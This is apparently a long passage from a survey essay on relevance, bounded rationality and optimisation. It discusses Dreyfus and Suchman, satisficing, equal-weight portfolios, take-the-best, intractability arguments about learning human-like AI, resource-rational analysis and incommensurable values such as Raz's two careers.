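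One reply is that people also overlook things, so a robot could use heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. Jerry Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to decide what the rules should ignore. The main obstacle is working out which facts are relevant, not the number of facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to realise that those are the things to look up.

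An optimiser could also try to choose its description of the situation by optimising, scoring each possible description by how much it improved the final choice and how long it took to use. But then it would need a list of possible descriptions and a way to predict their scores, which raises the same problem. In practice, a designer usually stops the regress by fixing the description in advance, as with the commuter's table.

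### Dreyfus on skill and Suchman on plans

Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they don't begin with a collection of neutral facts and then look for the important ones. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that a skilled person responds to a whole situation through body and habit. A gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until it looks right, without a distance in mind. A learner driver may change gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, but an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the car. Dreyfus thought that experts had stopped using rules, not that they followed the beginner's rules unconsciously.

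He and his brother Stuart tested this informally with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, and described the result in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Kaplan added up numbers read to him at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he didn't need to calculate consciously to play well at that speed, but he may still have been scoring moves unconsciously. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a neural network to play online blitz chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. It had learned from the evaluations of a conventional chess program, so what looks like intuition can be the stored result of a lot of calculation.

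Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied ordinary people instead of experts. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had written a plan for each job, and the system displayed instructions for the step the users seemed to have reached. It could detect little more than button presses and changes in the machine's state, so it missed what the users said to each other and where they looked. Sometimes the users made a mistake that the system registered as a correct step in another procedure. It kept giving instructions and they kept following them, so the misunderstanding could last for some time.

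The users worked out what an instruction meant by looking at the machine, trying something and seeing what happened. Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. She compared them to a canoeist's plan for getting through rapids, which helps to position the canoe well at the start. Once in the fast water, the canoeist has to rely on skill.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that a program can also respond to new observations and revise its plans. That is a fair answer to anyone who takes the photocopier to show the limits of computers in general, because that machine could observe very little. But Suchman's observations count against a model in which people select the best plan and then carry it out, because her users were still working out what their options were while they followed the instructions.

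### Can only living things pick out what matters?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further than Dreyfus. They argue that all living things, including bacteria, pick out what matters in their surroundings, and that no algorithm can completely capture how they do it. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a small world, where every problem is well defined, and a large world, where most are not. Their argument depends on five premises, and critics can dispute all but the first:

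- Organisms live in a large world. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to them, because relevant things have no property in common.
- Algorithms work only in small worlds, which a programmer has defined directly or indirectly. (Contested.)
- Using optimisation to find what is relevant leads to an infinite regress. (Contested.)
- Picking out what is relevant requires goals of one's own, and only systems that maintain themselves have such goals. (Contested.)
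- No algorithm can completely capture the way living things maintain themselves. (Contested, with a long technical literature.)

A cell makes the enzymes that drive its chemical reactions, and those reactions build the cell and make more enzymes. If the process stops, the cell dies. Jaeger and colleagues think this gives even a bacterium the basic goal of keeping itself going, and makes some things good or bad for it. On their account, a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin is already picking out what is relevant, even though it has no intentions.

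The claim that no algorithm can capture self-maintenance comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He called organisms "closed to efficient causation", meaning roughly that they produce the catalysts they need internally. According to Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, this idea is uncontroversial, but people have argued at length about Rosen's further claim that nobody can simulate an organism. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, wrote the closure in lambda-calculus, a formal language for computation. In another version of the paper, *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*, they conclude that a computer could in principle simulate it. Korbak (2023), whose standpoint is closer to that of Jaeger and colleagues,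 criticises Rosen in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* for treating living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. Enactivists, who think of the mind as something living bodies do, cannot accept either assumption.

Jaeger and colleagues concede in a note that computability is not the real issue. They say a program can calculate a circular process, whereas an organism physically builds the parts that build it. This difference is real, but it doesn't imply that the program will be worse at noticing the spoon. They also compare their argument to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of mathematics leaves some truths unproved. This is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorem doesn't show that organisms can do anything a computer can't.

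Their own example of the bacterium also weakens the argument from regress. The bacterium never had to decide that sugar was worth attending to, because it inherited the habit from ancestors that survived by having it. If natural selection can end the regress, training might do the same for a machine. Jaeger and colleagues answer that somebody else chooses what the machine is trained to achieve, so it has no goals of its own. They may be right that nothing matters *to* the machine, but a doctor can pick out the symptoms that are relevant to a patient's recovery even if the recovery makes no difference to the doctor. Similarly, a tea-making robot needs to know what matters for making the tea, but its goal can come from the person who wants the tea.

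Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can partly imitate the way organisms pick out what matters, but they call it a "pipe dream" that purely algorithmic systems will think and act like people. Their argument doesn't establish how good the imitation can become, so even if it is sound, we can't use it to predict which tasks machines will fail at.

### Heylighen on values as filters

In the preprint *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen also traces values to self-maintenance but draws a different conclusion about machines. He describes values as filters that direct attention to what is relevant. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain, fear and hunger guide it in other situations, and Heylighen thinks the animal never combines them all into a single utility score.

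He argues that a machine that strictly maximised a utility function would lack these filters and "would recreate the frame problem", because it would have to work out how every possible sequence of actions affected its utility. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. Outside games and texts, nobody can list the possibilities. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, hurricanes and much else. It would also have to consider how its precautions affected each other, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but the metal can rust.

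These numbers show that no machine can maximise utility by examining every sequence, but not that a machine with a single objective has to try. AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for the result of the game, examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won their match because training for that single objective had taught its neural network which moves were worth examining. Heylighen could reply that chess is a small world with a fixed list of legal moves, but then he couldn't use the number of possible chess games as evidence for his conclusion either.

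That leaves the weaker claim that an agent needs a sense of what usually matters as well as a definition of its goal, and that it must get this sense from somewhere. Heylighen thinks language models get theirs from human writing. They have no drive to survive and, in his view, no values of their own, but they have learned to continue a text in ways that people would find relevant and acceptable. Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, he thinks a system can use borrowed values to pick out what matters. His preprint offers arguments for this but no experiments.

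### What language models can and cannot yet do

In *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (The New Atlantis, 2021), William Hasselberger illustrates relevance with the coffee mug beside his laptop. He knows countless facts about it, such as that it would make a poor birthday present and that it had no role in the French Revolution. When a draught ruffles his papers, the only relevant fact is that the mug can serve as a paperweight. He also discusses the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." People see at once that "it" means the raincoat, but he called working this out "a real problem" for AI.

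The problem was already much smaller than he suggested. Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that language models trained on ambiguous sentences of this type had passed 90 per cent accuracy by 2019. Current chatbots handle the raincoat example without special training, and will suggest the mug if someone describes the draught and the objects on the desk.

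Language models pick out what is relevant without searching a list of facts about raincoats or mugs. A mechanism called attention compares each word in a text with the words before it and gives each earlier word a weight. If someone asks what was wet, "raincoat" might get a large weight and "bathtub" a small one. The model then combines information from the words in proportion to their weights. Training has adjusted billions of the model's numbers so that these weights are usually helpful. The number of comparisons depends on the length of the text, not on how much the model has learned, so the model avoids the delay that destroyed Dennett's robots.

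Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that language models are already general because they can attempt a new task that a user describes in the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Jaeger and colleagues that algorithms can solve only problems their rules already contain, unless "contain" covers anything a model can do after training. But the user has also partly decided what is relevant by describing the task. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a draught, some papers and a mug has already left out nearly everything else in the room.

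Models can also attend to things they should ignore. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from the models they tested, including DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may be harder to distract.

A harder test is to give a system a broad question and let it decide what to investigate. Heylighen cites work by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) as an early indication that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. But the agents' research could fail for many reasons besides a poor sense of what matters.

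### How Dreyfus's predictions turned out

Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time. His regress is a problem for systems that use explicit rules to decide what is relevant. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, was the main attempt to write down common sense as explicit rules. Its staff entered more than 20 million facts and rules without producing a machine with ordinary common sense.

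Hubert Dreyfus made claims about digital computers in general, several of which proved wrong. In 1972 he listed translation between natural languages and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns among the tasks no computer program could handle. Computers now do both routinely. He also argued that expert chess requires seeing which part of the board matters, and that counting out moves was a poor substitute. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov while examining up to 200 million positions a second.

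By 1992 Dreyfus was taking neural networks seriously because they could learn from examples without explicit rules. But he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a body like theirs. Language models have none of these, yet they generalise in recognisably human ways across a wide range of written tasks. Their success supports his view that common sense is not a list of facts and rules, but counts against his view that a machine needs a human-like body to acquire it. A defender of Dreyfus can correctly say that the models depend on human bodies indirectly, because people wrote the text they learned from, but this is a much weaker claim than the one he made.

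Language models complicate the idea that relevance must come before optimisation. A system needs some sense of what matters before it can choose well, but language models acquired most of theirs through optimisation, as training reduced their errors in predicting the next word. Their designers did not have to specify what was relevant, although they did train the models on text whose writers had already decided what was worth mentioning.

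## Limited knowledge and limited computing power

A commuter may have listed the right routes and know to judge them by time and money, but still have no idea how often the train gets stuck. If there are many routes and many things that could go wrong, the commuter may also lack the time to compare them all. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, argued that people are usually short of both knowledge and computing power, and that a theory of rational choice should start from those limits.

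### Satisficing and small worlds

Simon (1955) considered someone selling a house. To optimise, the seller would need to know the chances of every offer that might arrive later. Simon's seller instead sets an acceptable price, raises it if good offers come easily, lowers it if they don't, and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon later called this satisficing.

In 1956 Herbert Simon described an imaginary animal that needs only food, wanders at random and heads for any food it sees. If one place in 10,000 has food and each step brings 1,000 new places into view, the animal has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no food on a given step, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing none in 100 steps. An animal that can go 100 steps between meals will therefore hardly ever starve, and it doesn't need a utility function to survive.

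Satisficing can also be optimal. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe it as a possible solution to the problem of when to stop looking. Suppose that the net value of a second-hand bicycle to a buyer, after subtracting the price, is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, and inspecting each one takes time worth £2. A buyer who has found one with a net value of $r$ pounds can expect to gain $(100-r)^2/200$ pounds by inspecting another. This equals £2 when $r$ is 80, so the best policy is to take the first bicycle with a net value of at least £80.

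This buyer can calculate the best threshold because the example supplies the odds and the cost of looking. Leonard Savage already worried about such assumptions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to agents whose probabilities, like their utilities, come from their own preferences. He thought people could apply the theory only to small worlds, where they can list every relevant possibility and what each act would lead to. Jaeger and colleagues apply his distinction between small and large worlds to living things. Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and thought nobody could follow the first strictly even when planning a picnic. Later writers often reserve "small world" for cases in which the odds are known too, as in a lottery.

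### Equal division against fourteen portfolio models

Investing seems well suited to optimisation, because the objective is fairly clear and decades of prices are available. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. His method needs the average return of each asset, how much each return varies, and how each pair of returns moves together. For 50 assets, investors have to estimate 1,325 numbers from past prices.

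DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared fourteen optimising models, including Markowitz's and several designed to cope with errors in the estimates, with a rule that divides money equally among the available assets. They used seven sets of monthly returns. Each month they estimated each model's inputs from the previous 120 months, chose its portfolio, and recorded the portfolio's return the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets.

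| Dataset | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method, predicting | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

Markowitz's method easily beat equal division with hindsight, but when it was used to predict, its Sharpe ratio was lower in every dataset. None of the other models was consistently better than equal division either. One of the most successful minimised risk without using estimates of average return, and did not allow bets against any asset. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six datasets with reported results, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the published version of the study, reached the same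 overall conclusion.

DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with two assets that have the same true return of 8 per cent a year, have the same risk, and move almost exactly together. The best portfolio splits the money equally between them. If an investor wrongly estimates that the first returns 9 per cent, Markowitz's method recommends putting 635 per cent of the money into it and betting 535 per cent against the other. The one-point error has such a large effect because the method calculates the best portfolio as if the estimate were correct. With the real data, the recommended positions were far more extreme.

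They also calculated that, for values typical of the US stock market, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. In practice, investors use 60 or 120 months. Optimising does better when there are few assets, when the data cover a long period, and when the best portfolio is much better than an equal one.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known advocate of simple rules, writes that investors with fifty funds would have to wait about 500 years for the complex method to beat equal division. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, calls this a great story but warns that the research behind it is messier. The figure of 500 years, or 6,000 months, applies to Markowitz's basic method, not to every method that optimises, and DeMiguel and colleagues use equal division as a benchmark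 without recommending it. Later research has not settled the question. Li examined 13 related methods whose inventors claim to have beaten equal division, and warns that testing a method on only a few datasets can make it look better than it is. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and still found equal division hard to beat.

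### Take-the-best

Equal division ignores all the data. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule in 1996 that uses some of it. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities has more people, and knows facts such as whether each has a university or a football team in the top league. The rule, called take-the-best, works like this:

1. Rank the cues by validity. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers it gives when one city has the feature and the other doesn't.
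2. Check the most valid cue. If only one of the two cities has the feature, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise check the next cue, and guess if no cue separates the cities.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the take-the-best heuristic on 20 datasets, on subjects including house prices, drop-out rates in Chicago schools and the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to half of the cases in a dataset and used it to predict the other half. The other methods included multiple regression, which finds the cue weights that minimise the squared error on the data used for fitting, and a method that counts the cues for and against, weighting them equally.

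| Method | Cues checked per comparison | Correct on data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression predicted the new data worst, although it had fitted the old data best. But the margin was small, and it depended on the researchers turning every cue into a yes or a no. When they used the exact numbers instead, regression predicted about as well as the other methods. Flexible methods also tend to catch up as they get more data.

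Take-the-best does well where each cue outweighs all the weaker ones combined. If the cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues can never outweigh the first one that separates two cities, so the rule makes the same choices as someone who uses all the correct weights.

Critics such as Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson object that take-the-best looks simple only because somebody has already ranked the cues, which requires comparing a large number of pairs. Gigerenzer's group answers that people may inherit a good order or learn it from others. Separate experiments by Arndt Bröder and by Ben Newell and David Shanks tested whether people actually use the rule. More participants followed it when they had to pay for each cue, but many bought more information than it requires.

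### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain these results by dividing prediction error into bias and variance, and researchers have since applied the same division to the mistakes of AI systems. Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the true value on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the estimates change from one sample to another. The expected squared error in estimating a fixed quantity is the squared bias plus the variance.

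Suppose one route to the office takes 36 minutes on average and another takes 40, and single journeys on each route vary with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. A commuter logs journeys on both routes to give colleagues an expected arrival time. The commuter could calculate a separate average for each route or one pooled average for both. The separate averages are unbiased, while the pooled average has a bias of 2 minutes for each route. But the pooled average uses twice as many journeys, so its variance is half as large.

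| Journeys logged on each route | Error with separate averages | Error with one pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 36 = 36 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| 18 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 40 | 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 |

With only a few journeys, it is better to ignore the real difference between the routes, but after 18 journeys on each, it becomes better to take it into account. Dividing money equally is a more extreme case of pooling. It uses no data, so its variance is zero, and its only error comes from the difference between an equal portfolio and the best one.

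Gigerenzer and his colleagues take such results to show that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love disagree in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018). Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and revises it using the data. The paper's Bayesian models had priors of adjustable strength. With a very weak prior, the models behaved like ordinary regression. As the prior became infinitely strong, one model made the same choices as take-the-best and another the same choices as the rule that gives all cues equal weight. In the simulations, models with priors of intermediate strength predicted best, so giving some information less weight worked better than discarding it.

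The commuter with four journeys on each route can do the same by starting from the pooled average and moving 18 per cent of the way towards a route's own average, which reduces the expected squared error from 22 to about 21.3. However, 18 per cent is the best proportion only because the true averages differ by 4 minutes, and a commuter who knew that would have little need for the log. Parpart and colleagues show that an optimiser with the right prior does at least as well as a simple rule. In a large world nobody supplies the right prior, and a bad one can increase the expected squared error by more than the 0.7 that the right one would remove.

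### Problems that nobody has time to solve

More data would not help an optimiser that lacks the time to use it. A problem with a vast number of options can still be tractable. Algorithms quickly find the best way to assign Dantzig's 70 people to 70 jobs, because the value of putting one person in one job does not depend on where the others go. Suppose instead that a manager wants to seat 70 people at 70 desks so that those who work together walk as little as possible. The best desk for each person then depends on where everyone else sits, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, although nobody has proved it, that no algorithm can solve every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

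The manager might settle for a nearly optimal plan, which works well for some problems. But for the seating problem, even guaranteeing a plan with at most ten times the minimum walking is NP-hard.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has argued since the 2000s that many models of the mind require intractable computations. A Bayesian model might claim that people who see a colleague arrive late and soaked infer the most probable combination of causes. Finding that combination is NP-hard unless the model restricts how the possible causes affect one another. Modellers often answer that the brain only approximates the solution. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij replied that approximation is also intractable in general, whether it means finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one or finding one that resembles it. Saying that people only behave as if they optimise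 doesn't avoid the problem, because their actual mental processes must still produce nearly optimal choices in time.

These results concern the hardest cases, so they do not rule out Bayesian models of the mind. The inference is often quick if only a few causes interact. Van Rooij and her colleagues therefore want modellers to state which restrictions make the task manageable, and to check that people do well when the restrictions hold and badly when they don't. This makes the models easier to test.

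### A proof about human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use intractability to argue for something much bolder: that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in various situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program $A$ below a certain size such that, for a randomly chosen situation $s$,

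$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in situation $s$, and $n$ measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so if one behaviour in four would be human-like, the program has to be right slightly more than 25 per cent of the time. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. The learning method only needs a reasonable chance of finding such a program.

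The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. Somebody has a source of questions with yes-or-no answers, and knows that one of two things is true: either a short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to find out which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked, she could solve this problem quickly in three steps:

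1. Give the method samples from the source, as if they were records of human behaviour, and let it produce several programs.
2. Test each program on new samples.
3. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, conclude that a perfect short program exists. Otherwise conclude that none does.

Since the original problem is intractable, no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like in easy tests but differ greatly from people in careful ones. They extend this to substantial parts of the mind, such as language, arguing that if engineers could quickly build and combine the parts, they would have a quick way of building the whole.

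In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that a method for learning anything would be intractable, but argues that Dr Ingenia doesn't face this problem. The proof assumes that her method must work on any data a fast program could generate, including data from a cipher designed to hide patterns. But she only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, human chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

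He adds that the same proof, with "labelled photographs" in place of "human behaviour", would show that machines cannot learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection on which they have succeeded since 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues might try to restore the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that a learner who also saw the written steps might find the task much easier.

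His objection seems to me decisive against the theorem as a claim about AI.

The theorem shows that some behaviour is too hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour can feasibly be learned. A learning method may happen to suit it, as certain neural networks suit photographs, or nobody may ever find one that does.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Language models seem to be a counterexample, because they continue a text in a plausibly human way far more often than a random choice of words would. The theorem cannot show whether existing systems meet the standard, because it describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, not how hard it is to learn situations of any particular size.

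### Making the best use of a limited mind

Optimisation's defenders can accept most of what Simon said about limits and include the limits in the problem. Lieder and Griffiths call this resource-rational analysis. They ask which decision rule would be best for a brain that has only certain basic operations, each of which takes time. In a slightly simplified form, the best rule is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\; \big( E[u(\text{result of } h)] - E[\text{cost of running } h] \big)$$

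Here $H$ is the set of rules that the brain can carry out, and the cost of a rule depends on how much time and attention it takes and what else the person could have done with them. Suppose the commuter normally takes the bus out of habit. Glancing at a live travel map takes 2 minutes and saves £1.20 on average, while a full comparison of all the routes takes 10 minutes and saves £1.50. If the commuter's time is worth 20 pence a minute, the glance gains 80 pence overall and the full comparison loses 50 pence.

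Doing this calculation every morning would use up the time it was supposed to save the commuter. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to do it themselves, because evolution, learning and childhood development have usually found a good rule already. They also weaken the standard, so that a rule only has to be the best one given what a person's experience and ancestry have revealed about the world.

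To apply the method, a researcher first describes the problem that some part of the mind solves and guesses which operations are available and what resources each one uses. The researcher then derives the best rule, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, for example, assumes that people divide their limited attention in the best way. It can explain why consumers don't become more careful with money as their bank balance falls, even though they could check the balance for free.

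In this reply, people don't compare every option, and optimisation applies instead to the rules they use. But evolution and learning then need a way to find the best rules. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Maria Otworowska, van Rooij and colleagues showed that finding a good set of simple rules for an environment can be intractable, which is a problem for Gigerenzer as well. Here too the result concerns the hardest cases, and natural selection only has to produce rules better than those of competitors. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits too, so they don't expect people's rules to be perfect.

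### Just-so stories

Biologists had a similar argument decades earlier. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who divided an organism into traits and explained each one as the best solution to some problem. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. Putting a dome on rounded arches creates such spaces, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the builders wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists invented another, and if a trait looked imperfect, they called it the best compromise between several purposes.

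Biologists such as John Maynard Smith replied that they were testing particular assumptions about what an animal gains and what limits it, not whether nature is perfect. Geoff Parker, for example, studied how long male dung flies mate. The longer a male mates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for another female. Parker measured these gains and delays and calculated that the best mating time was about 41 minutes. The flies took about 36. If he had calculated 10 minutes, that would have shown that something in the model was badly wrong.

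In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that Bayesian modellers can choose the priors and the objective after seeing the results, and seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model fits equally well. The size-weight illusion shows how much freedom modellers have. When people lift two objects of the same weight, the smaller one feels heavier. A prior that larger things weigh more should make the larger one feel heavier, so some researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In 2016 Megan Peters and colleagues explained it with a Bayesian model based on people's expectations about density. They may be right, but a theory that can explain an effect and its opposite needs independent evidence for its priors.

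In a reply to Bowers and Davis, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues said that Bayesian modelling is a framework for stating theories, and that experiments test the individual theories. Lieder and Griffiths likewise call resource-rational analysis a "methodological device" and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that a successful model is weak evidence that people make the best use of their minds, particularly since a researcher may stop revising a model once its assumptions are realistic, even if people still behave quite differently from its predictions.

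If one button pays out 70 per cent of the time and another pays out the other 30 per cent, people often press the first about 70 per cent of the time instead of always. This wins on only 58 per cent of presses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always pressing the first would win on 70 per cent. Edward Vul and colleagues suggested that people decide by running a few mental simulations, and that if each simulation takes time, making many quick decisions may earn more than making fewer good ones. But always pressing the better button needs no simulation, so the explanation works only if the mind has to simulate, which needs separate evidence.

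Resource-rational models can fail a test when researchers fix the costs and the objective in advance. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues studied tasks in which people watch moving dots and judge which way most of them are going. They calculated how much evidence a person should collect before answering to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people collect more than that, although psychologists often accuse them of deciding too fast. A modeller could still classify this behaviour as optimal by assuming that participants dislike mistakes for their own sake. To avoid a just-so story, the modeller would have to measure that dislike in another task and use the same value here.

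In *Optimization as Constraint*, Sidney Winter argues that economists' commitment to optimising actors leads them to build models as parables and judge them by their elegance, at the expense of studying how the economy works.

In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the evidence on perception because defenders of optimality had accused critics of picking out a few unfavourable studies. They found many reports of suboptimal decisions and sorted them into eight classes. For example, when a faint signal appears on most trials, people become more willing to say they saw it, but usually not by as much as they should. People also give the wrong weights to evidence from different senses and misjudge how confident they should be. Rahnev and Denison did not conclude that perception is generally bad. They recommended that researchers stop asking whether a decision is optimal and instead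 build models of how people make it, then test them on many different tasks.

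## Values that do not fit on a single scale

With more knowledge and time, the commuter could predict journeys better, but would still need a rate for converting minutes into pence to choose a route. At 20 pence a minute, the time and money each route takes can be combined into one number. Nobody has such a rate for choosing between two careers, or between staying near a friend and taking a better job elsewhere, and many philosophers think there is no correct rate to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces this view to Isaiah Berlin, who thought that liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, however much people learn about them.

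Philosophers call such values incommensurable, though they use the word for several loosely related ideas (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). People can sometimes rank options without a common measure. For example, someone may be sure that porridge is a better breakfast than cereal without knowing how much better. Pairs that people cannot rank at all are a bigger problem for a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one of them is larger.

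### Two careers and a pay rise

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. One might conclude that they are equally good, but a pay rise gives a way to test this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra £1,000 a year is better than the same career without it.
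3. The legal career with the extra £1,000 is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so the extra £1,000 would make law better than music.
5. It does not, so the original careers are not equally good.

Suppose music has a utility of 50. Law must then have 50 too, because any other number would make one career better. The pay rise brings law to, say, 51, which puts it ahead of music and contradicts the third step. By contrast, if two shops sell the same tin of soup at the same price, a shopper who really is indifferent between them will choose whichever one takes a penny off.

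This is called the small-improvement argument. Versions of it about preferences go back to the 1950s, and Savage hinted at the possibility in *The Foundations of Statistics*.

One reply is that one career is better but the person doesn't know which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would still have been hard if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be. Ignorance also doesn't explain why the pay rise makes no difference. Suppose that law is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100, while music is certain to be worth 80. Both have an expected utility of 80, so an extra £1,000 should decide between them. Someone still undecided might say that she can't put odds on how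 her life as a lawyer would turn out, but then she isn't maximising expected utility.

Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. John Broome and others think the claim that law is the better career is likewise neither true nor false, whereas a believer in incommensurability says it is false. This explanation requires few new assumptions, because everyone already accepts that words are vague. Broome also argued that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument depends on.

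Ruth Chang, who named the small-improvement argument, objects to treating hard choices between values as vague cases, because people may settle a vague case by stipulation. If nobody can say whether a vehicle is a bus, a council can decide that it is one. But a court can't decide where a child should live by picking one precise meaning of "the child's best interests" at random.

The dispute about vagueness matters more to a theory of value than to a model of choice. If it is vague whether law is better than music, a utility function that gives law 50 and music 49 is still more precise than the facts it represents. There would be a single correct ranking for the function to describe only if the reply from ignorance succeeds.

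### Parity

Chang thinks people wrongly assume that if two options are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. She adds a fourth relation, parity, so she doesn't conclude from the argument that the two careers are impossible to compare. Two things are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are too different to be equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

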